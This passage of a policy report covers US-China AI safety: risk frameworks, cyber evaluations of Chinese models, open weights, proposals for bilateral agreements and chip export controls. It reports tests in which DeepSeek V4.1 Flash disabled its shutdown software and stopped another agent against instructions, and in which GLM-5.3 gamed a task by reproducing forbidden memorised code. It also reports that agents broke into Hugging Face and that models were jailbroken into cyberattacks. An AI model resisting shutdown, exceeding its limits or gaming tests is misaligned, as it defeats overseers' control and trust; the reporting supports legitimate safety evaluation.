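In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which supplies the thresholds that the pledge lacks. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, without control;
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people to pursue a hidden aim;
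- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

Each area has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the authors consider intolerable. A developer tests a model and places it in one of three zones according to the result. In the green zone, below the yellow line, the developer may release the model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both.

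Shanghai AI Lab ran these tests on recent frontier models, and all of them landed in the green or yellow zones. The laboratory has since made the tests harder, for instance by adding 17 complex scenarios to its cyberattack benchmark. In the newer round, it also found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if as little as 1% to 5% of its training data was bad, which is a risk for companies that retrain models on data they have not checked.

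On paper, the framework is stricter than the pledge and close to what the Seoul signatories promised to write. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab is the only developer that clearly uses it. No big commercial signatory is publicly known to have committed to stopping at the framework's red lines. The lab also helped set the red lines it measures models against. No model has crossed one, so nobody knows whether a Chinese developer would suspend a valuable project if that happened.

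### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs a separate platform that tracks models' risks over time, giving each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An early edition, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, reported that the highest index on record had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in all four domains. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spiked early and then improved somewhat. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability, since the GPT and Claude models scored low despite being highly capable.

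The trend in 2026 was mixed at first and then worsened. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference and said the indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. This rise doesn't show that the models had become several times more dangerous since the spring, because an index that jumps at a threshold can rise sharply after a small change in ability, and a new version of a platform may not be comparable with the old one.

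These results show little sign that Concordia AI favors the officials and companies it writes about, even though it works inside China and needs their goodwill. Its index rated American models safer than Chinese ones, and it announced the steep rise at China's own AI showcase.

### What testers found about cyberattacks

Some of the least flattering results come from CAICT, the state think tank that announced the pledge and had good reason to want it to look successful. In November 2025, eleven months after the companies signed the pledge, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Concordia AI reported that CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer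 than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. CAICT tested no American models, so the results don't show whether Chinese models were worse.

CAISI and others have compared the two countries' models directly. The table gives the main results on cyber ability.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of goals reached in building attacks on known browser flaws (CAISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
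| CTF-Archive: share of 285 hacking puzzles solved (CAISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2: 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8: 48.4%; Claude Mythos Preview: 65.6%; GPT-5.5: 70.5% |
| "The Last Ones": average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Most capable models: 28.5 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once (Irregular, October 2026) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test |
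| Working attacks on software flaws, as a share of attempts (Anthropic, September 2026) | GLM-5.3: 12% | Claude Mythos: 14% |

A high score here means a model could do more harm if misused, which does not by itself break the pledge. Keeping the pledge depends on whether the developer's safeguards stop the model from using that ability to help an attacker, and Chinese models did badly on this.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it never refused when they gave it ten practical tasks in building an attack without saying that they meant harm. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, it resisted all 31 public methods tested for hijacking an agent by hiding an attacker's instructions in emails or documents.

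The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. In one attempt out of ten, it got through the whole of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. By late October, Concordia AI was reporting that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

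GLM-5.3 is more capable still. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used the version that Z.ai had officially released, and the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. It took over an application, used it to reach internal services and coordinated its actions across several machines. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story.

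### How far to trust the testers

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and it has sometimes mixed safety concerns with competitive ones. When it first evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, CAISI listed the models' cost and low adoption as shortcomings along with their poor security, and warned that DeepSeek was speeding the global spread of Chinese AI. Anthropic sells a rival product and wants tighter chip controls on China.

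CAISI's safeguard tests also favoured the American models. CAISI accessed those models through the cloud, with all the protections that ordinary users encounter. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service, and acknowledged that testing that service might have given different results. It would be unfair to use these tests to compare how conscientious the two countries' companies are, but they are a reasonable measure of what a criminal could do, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 just as easily as CAISI did.

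The findings on GLM-5.3 come from Japanese as well as American testers. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which rated the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's measurements are also better than its 2025 rhetoric might suggest. It first checked its setup by reproducing scores that Z.ai had published, and it acknowledged where GLM-5.2 did well. Its results are probably sound, but they cover only the dangers that Washington chose to look for.

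### Models that disobey

The tests described so far concern people misusing a model. Fewer tests cover loss of control, and some of the most informative public work on it comes, unusually, from a Chinese group. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The group told Reuters that it received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek.

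AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the new model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in scenarios that involved blackmail or dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. The researchers thought its drive to finish the job could override caution. They also warned that it often seemed to recognise tests, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

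Irregular found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3. The testers asked it to find flaws they had planted in open-source code and told it not to reproduce code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway, and reached correct answers that way. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reported Irregular's concern that a company that rewards such answers in training could teach a model to ignore instructions. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory in related tests, but those tests did not forbid it.

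None of this shows that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones. In September Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators by itself, although OpenAI's agents had done so in July.

### The dispute over open weights

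Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers. Publishing weights makes several pledges harder to keep. A company that runs a model itself can screen requests, watch for suspicious use, ban attackers and repair safeguards that someone has bypassed, but it cannot do any of this for copies that others run.

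Z.ai said it had protected its GLM-5.3 model with systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring apply to Z.ai's own service. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can remove it. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

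So a developer that has pledged to take suitable measures for open-source projects has to take almost all of them before release. It can test the model, train it to refuse, warn the makers of vulnerable software, delay the weights or decide never to publish them. A two-week delay is a modest step by this standard. Anthropic had given its own Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues count five months between that announcement and their report on GLM-5.3.

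The further open models trail closed ones, the more warning defenders get. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in cyber abilities. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By either estimate, an attacker can now download a model with cyber abilities close to those the best American laboratories' models had earlier the same year.

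Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can download the models too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried American models, but their guardrails made them refuse to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A model can't easily tell a defender studying an attack from a criminal planning one, so strict safeguards can prevent victims from getting help. Z.ai based its case for GLM-5.3 on this point, and offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs with a GLM model. Even Anthropic's researchers accepted that the model's abilities could benefit defenders.

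Open weights also cost less to use, anyone can adapt them without asking the developer, and they make a company's promises easier to check. CAISI and Irregular could study Z.ai's models in detail because they had the weights, whereas outsiders need the developer's help to test a closed model with its filters off. Chinese companies are therefore more open to inspection than one would expect from their thin safety reports, although the inspection often happens after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

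Defenders benefit most when they can act quickly, as large software companies usually can. A hospital or small town may take months to install a patch, and during that time the same model helps attackers. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because no equivalent of a software patch exists. GLM-5.2's tendency to answer sensitive biology questions is therefore a more serious problem in an open model than it would be in a closed one, although CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether its answers were right.

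The companies in this dispute all have money at stake. Restrictions on open weights would help OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, while Chinese developers have won customers around the world by releasing open models. Both governments are undecided. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. In October, Concordia AI concluded that Beijing's new export controls on AI would not stop Chinese developers from releasing open weights.

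## The case for narrow agreements with China

Some American specialists think the United States should seek limited agreements on AI with China whether or not Chinese leaders are sincere. They argue that some attacks and accidents would hurt both countries, so Americans benefit when Chinese laboratories become more careful. Some supporters want the two governments only to compare methods of testing models, while others want them to agree in advance on when development should slow down.

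### Why sincerity might not matter

The case for narrow agreements starts from a risk that both countries share. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that someone could use a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid from China, the United States or India. American safeguards don't stop a criminal who uses a Chinese model, and America's technical lead offers only brief protection. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

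Mistakes by American AI laboratories threaten China too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists these incidents alongside later ones in which Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K3 acted outside the limits of safety tests. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suspects that the Communist Party worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, because the party thinks it has Chinese laboratories under control. Carnegie's researchers had argued the reverse in 2025, partly because China blocks many foreign products. But blocking a product doesn't keep out an agent that breaks into computers, so the summer's incidents favour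 the newer view.

If each country is exposed to the other's models, each gains when those models become safer. Sheehan argues that this holds even between rivals. He imagines a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want their adversaries to adopt it. The effects of real techniques are harder to quantify, and Sheehan warns that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it.

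The usual historical precedent, Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety, is imperfect. Knight and Singer recall that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Castro (2025), writing in China Daily, also used the Cold War to argue that two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws. But a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful, while a good AI test can show a developer which abilities to improve.

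Talking also takes little effort, and some former officials think it would be worthwhile even if it led to no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings, and they will be less frank if they think the Americans came to look for theirs.

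Finally, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University's security centre, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that one government could mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system for a deliberate attack. Governments that distrust each other might have too little time to discover the mistake before retaliating.

Earlier channels have a discouraging record. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes that during the spy balloon incident of 2023 the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. A channel may therefore fail in a political confrontation, when the two governments would need it most, even if it works well for accidents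 that embarrass nobody.

These arguments support talking and sharing much more strongly than they support slowing down. A country can benefit from giving away a safety technique even if its rival gives nothing back, but if it stops a training run alone, it may simply lose ground. Wagman (2026) therefore argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back.

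### Proposals to compare notes

Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, regardless of what the other did, and the two would warn each other about new threats and share methods of detecting them. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registration and quickly revised standards without copying its censorship.

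Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with how to organise red-teaming. He thinks China now has something to contribute because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to his company's.

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. They apply this rule to laboratory studies that measure whether a model helps people make dangerous substances. Officials could discuss laboratory security and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones. Officials would not disclose the exact methods that experts use to get help from the model, or any technique that requires access to a model's inner workings.

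MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to infrastructure. They would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. American negotiators would also not use the talks to press China to restrict its open models, though the two sides could still discuss how to make them more secure. Dropping this demand is a substantial concession, given how easily attackers can strip open models of safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander think the demand would fail anyway, since Beijing would see it as a way to hold back Chinese companies.

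They reject two bolder ideas as unrealistic for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo has suggested red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

Several other proposals aim to keep the two countries in contact. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommends "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for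 AI dialogue* (2026). Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit but still wanted the leaders to start building channels they would need later.

Politicians have been vaguer. After the Beijing summit, Semafor found senators of both parties open to talks. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted to discuss "parameters" that would produce some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was not opposed but wanted more details. Neither senator said what either government should do.

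### Proposals to slow down or certify

The Center for American Progress published the most detailed list of requests shortly before the New York talks in September. It wanted the two governments to:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- define which "genuine security threat" from frontier AI would justify slowing development;
- form a working group on the pace of development and announce when it would meet;
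- declare that research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions and under control should be public;
- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on loss of control.

It also suggested that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China's state broadcaster, which had called for separating such threats from ordinary technological competition. Within days, the two governments agreed to a version of the red phone and to further meetings, but not to the definition or to anything about pace.

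Under this plan, American laboratories would publish their research on alignment and control. The think tank argues that this would be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the results into open models that people use worldwide. It also claims that better control techniques bring no lasting competitive advantage, which is doubtful because a company whose agents reliably follow instructions has a better product to sell.

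Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, would go further. She wants the two countries to agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. The United States would then be unable to press ahead, possibly when its lead was most valuable.

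On 8 September, Bessent had rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Wagman's answer is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that both countries prefer to comply. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control suits AI at this stage. He told the Brookings event that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

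MacCarthy (2026) made a quite different proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, which Tech Policy Press published on the same day that his more cautious article with Schonander appeared. Under it, a neutral technical body would write standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them before release. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to make sure that foreign open models had passed before hosting them. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

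The United States would then give up the option of banning Chinese models that passed, and so lose a way to protect American AI companies from cheaper competitors. MacCarthy thinks a ban would be expensive in any case, citing an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models. His scheme would protect law-abiding American customers better than it would stop attackers, who could download an uncertified model from a foreign site.

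### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Topics | Who would take part | Dependence on trust | What the US would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Tests for dangerous abilities, including evasion of human control | Officials; unofficial experts on less sensitive subjects | Low | Some testing methods |
| Knight and Singer | Testing and safeguards for extreme risks | Officials, with experts close to government | Low | Some testing methods, but no findings |
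| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyber, weapons, unreliable models | Senior officials paired with technical experts | Low | Pressure on China's open models in these talks |
| Godek and Elmgren | AI risks and incidents | Officials in regular meetings | Moderate, since each side must report candidly | Some information about incidents |
| Kimmel | Weapons and non-state actors first | Officials, advised by companies and scientists | Low at first | Some information about incidents |
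| Xiao | Non-state misuse first, then malfunctions | Officials and a technical working group | Moderate | New sanctions or technology curbs just before talks |
| Center for American Progress | Loss of control, pace | Officials, scientists, companies, safety groups | Low for research, high for slowing down | Secrecy of alignment and control research |
| Wagman | Pace, tied to warning signs | Governments | High, unless each side can catch cheating | Freedom to press ahead when the signs appear |
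| MacCarthy | Cyber, biological weapons, loss of control | Standards body and auditors | Low, since auditors test the model itself | The option of excluding Chinese models that pass |

The most popular starting point for a narrow agreement is the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met in an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua, and members of both delegations co-wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

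Kimmel tested this preference by asking seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate 12 topics for value and chance of progress. Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores. Both groups mostly thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only 13 people, most of them Kimmel's contacts, but the results suggest that experience of negotiating with China lowers expectations more than it changes goals.

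Cyberattacks are the most urgent subject and perhaps the most awkward. Xiao would start with cyberattacks and biology, and suggests that the governments list kinds of infrastructure that are off limits to AI-enabled attacks. Asia Society warns that cyber is especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It says weapons of mass destruction may be easier to discuss because neither government wants knowledge of how to make them to spread. On loss of control, Sheehan sees room for technical exchanges about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and about how to build test environments that models can't escape.

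The proposals also differ on who should take part. Knight and Singer want to involve researchers from institutions such as Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, who understand the technology and have access to officials. Singer would also have American AI companies advise their government on what it can safely disclose, though their advice would need to be checked for self-interest. Chan thinks official talks matter most because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". These preferences are compatible, but a meeting led by trade officials, like the one in New York, satisfies only Chan's.

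None of the proposals relies on China's goodwill, though Xiao says progress will probably require "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She asks governments not to impose new restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington imposed some three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi discussed AI anyway. The proposals still differ in how much a country would lose if the other cheated. It would lose little under an agreement on testing methods but could lose its lead under an agreed slowdown, so a slowdown depends on whether the two countries can check each other's promises.

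### Can either government follow through?

Supporters of talks have themselves raised a serious objection, that even if Trump and Xi wanted an agreement, their officials might be unable to say where a dangerous threshold lies or make a company respect it. The objection is based on the gap that Asia Society sees in both countries between expertise in testing models and authority over them.

In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing models, but it has no regulatory power and depends on voluntary arrangements with companies. Politics has also disrupted its work. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, but it published its findings on GLM-5.2 in July.

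Other American agencies have some of what a negotiator would need. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency has cyber expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward participant in early talks with China. Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff. An executive order in June created a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release. Companies take part voluntarily, however, and the process largely leaves out biology and loss of control.

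The American government has more authority over model releases than this account suggests. In June it used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public for a time. The Center for American Progress describes the resulting system as secret, de facto licensing from which Chinese open models are exempt. American officials can't easily compare procedures with Beijing if they won't publish their own at home.

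China has similar gaps. The internet regulator can refuse to register a model, but its expertise is mainly in content. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the ministries that matter. CAISI has no obvious Chinese counterpart, since CnAISDA does no testing itself. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would complicate any role for the academy.

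Asia Society blames the failure of the Geneva talks partly on both governments sending generalists. But Knight and Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. If they are right, better American preparation alone would not have made the talks succeed.

Asia Society proposes building layered channels between the United States and China over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, national security and diplomatic officials would supervise them, and the first agreements would cover cyber and biological misuse. Asia Society wants more funding for CAISI and hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members with real authority. It also wants American officials to build relationships with China's safety researchers, whom they have mostly ignored so far. The plan is somewhat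 circular, because productive talks need capable institutions on both sides and Asia Society expects the talks to help create them.

Others suggest steps that governments could take sooner. Xiao proposes that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points and later develop them into a fuller crisis system. Kimmel wants the US government to ask companies, scientists and safety groups for public comments on the agenda, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain use its AI Security Institute to keep technical discussions going with the United States and with China when relations between those two countries are bad.

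The shortage of capacity matters less for the modest proposals. Experts can compare testing methods without any power over companies, and an emergency contact needs only enough authority to pass on a warning quickly. Wagman's plan, by contrast, would need an agency in each country that could recognise a warning sign inside a private laboratory and order the work to stop.

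## The case for conceding little and relying on the US lead

Other Americans think their country's safety depends far more on staying ahead in AI than on anything China promises. They accept talks with China but oppose loosening chip controls, slowing American laboratories or handing over technical knowledge in exchange for assurances. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI Dialogue, holds a version of this view. Trump put it more bluntly in September, when he played down the need for a slowdown and told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

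### What talks might cost

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, doubts that the United States and China should have a channel for AI talks. After the Beijing summit in May, he told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Even supporters of talks share some of this concern, since a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Companies are cautious too, and the New York Times reported that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

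The best-documented way American know-how reaches Chinese laboratories is commercial. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting it through ordinary subscriptions and resold access to American models. Officials would give away much less if they compared testing methods but kept their findings to themselves, as Knight and Singer propose. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit what negotiators may disclose, but a weaker reason to refuse talks.

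Talks could also raise China's standing. In September, China's commerce ministry said it was willing to discuss AI with Washington on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". A formal dialogue would make the two governments look like joint managers of the technology, which would help China recruit members for the World AI Cooperation Organization it launched in July. But if Washington boycotted talks, it would be easy to portray as reckless for refusing even to discuss AI accidents.

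The sceptics have more evidence for their fear that Beijing will offer talk about safety in return for chips. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai asked most for relief from American blacklists, and trade negotiators are handling the AI talks. Such a bargain would be lopsided, because Beijing could quietly drop a promise about testing after Washington had sold chips it could not take back. So far the administration has not made such a bargain. It relaxed its policy on one chip in January, eight months before the New York talks, and tightened other rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

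The rest of the case is that a lead benefits Americans in two ways. Defenders who get a powerful model first can repair their software before attackers have anything as good, which was the point of Anthropic's selective release of Mythos Preview. A lead might also give Washington leverage, because the country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement. These benefits are hard to combine, because using chips as leverage means being willing to sell some if China offers enough in return, and most people who want to rely on the lead would rather not sell any. The defenders' advantage is also short-lived, because open models with similar cyber abilities follow within months.

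### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

People who doubt China's word can point to the agreement Xi made with President Barack Obama in September 2015. Each government promised not to hack trade secrets, or knowingly support such hacking, to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline, much as Trump and Xi did for AI eleven years later.

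For a while, Chinese hackers did break into fewer companies. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure had both contributed. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's 2015 visit American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

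The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign that had continued after the agreement.

The sceptics are right that China broke a specific written promise within about three years. But the same case counts against refusing to talk, because Obama got the promise by negotiating while threatening sanctions, and American companies may have lost fewer secrets while China kept it. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, because the September 2026 texts commit the two governments only to exchange views and build an incident channel. China's 2024 commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons is more specific. So is the promise that Bessent says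 Xi made in Shenzhen, that humans will be involved in major military decisions, though Beijing's published account of the meeting does not mention it.

### Nvidia's H200

American chip policy in 2026 began with a concession. Until January, officials reviewed requests to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would refuse unless the seller gave them a strong reason not to. On 15 January the Commerce Department changed this to a case-by-case review. The new policy, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also covers weaker chips and rival products of similar power. To qualify for it, a seller must certify, among other things, that:

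- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips, in the United States, before they leave;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.

These conditions protect American supply and keep chips from banned users, but none requires a Chinese buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or delay a risky release. Washington therefore made concessions on chips without getting anything on AI safety, the opposite of using chips as leverage.

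The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in late November. Bessent credited this to Trump's "very firm line", and said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne). If he is right about the orders, an offer of more H200s would not get Beijing to concede much. Better chips might, but only if Washington were willing to allow their sale.

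### The rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. An operator that buys chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving a large Chinese client.

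According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance, a measure of raw computing speed, above 12 million. The January policy on the H200 covers chips that score below 21,000. A little over 570 chips at the top of that range would reach the threshold, a small number compared with the clusters that train frontier models. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

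The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporters file reports. The remote-access restriction exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

The restrictions are less absolute than some headlines suggested, because officials will consider applications for remote access case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the department grants.

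### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress wants to go further, and in July its members attached three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported Beijing's objection to the bills on 17 July, the day Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must stay under human control. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

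The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act were all in the House's final text in December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The package also targets sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as the Dutch company ASML.

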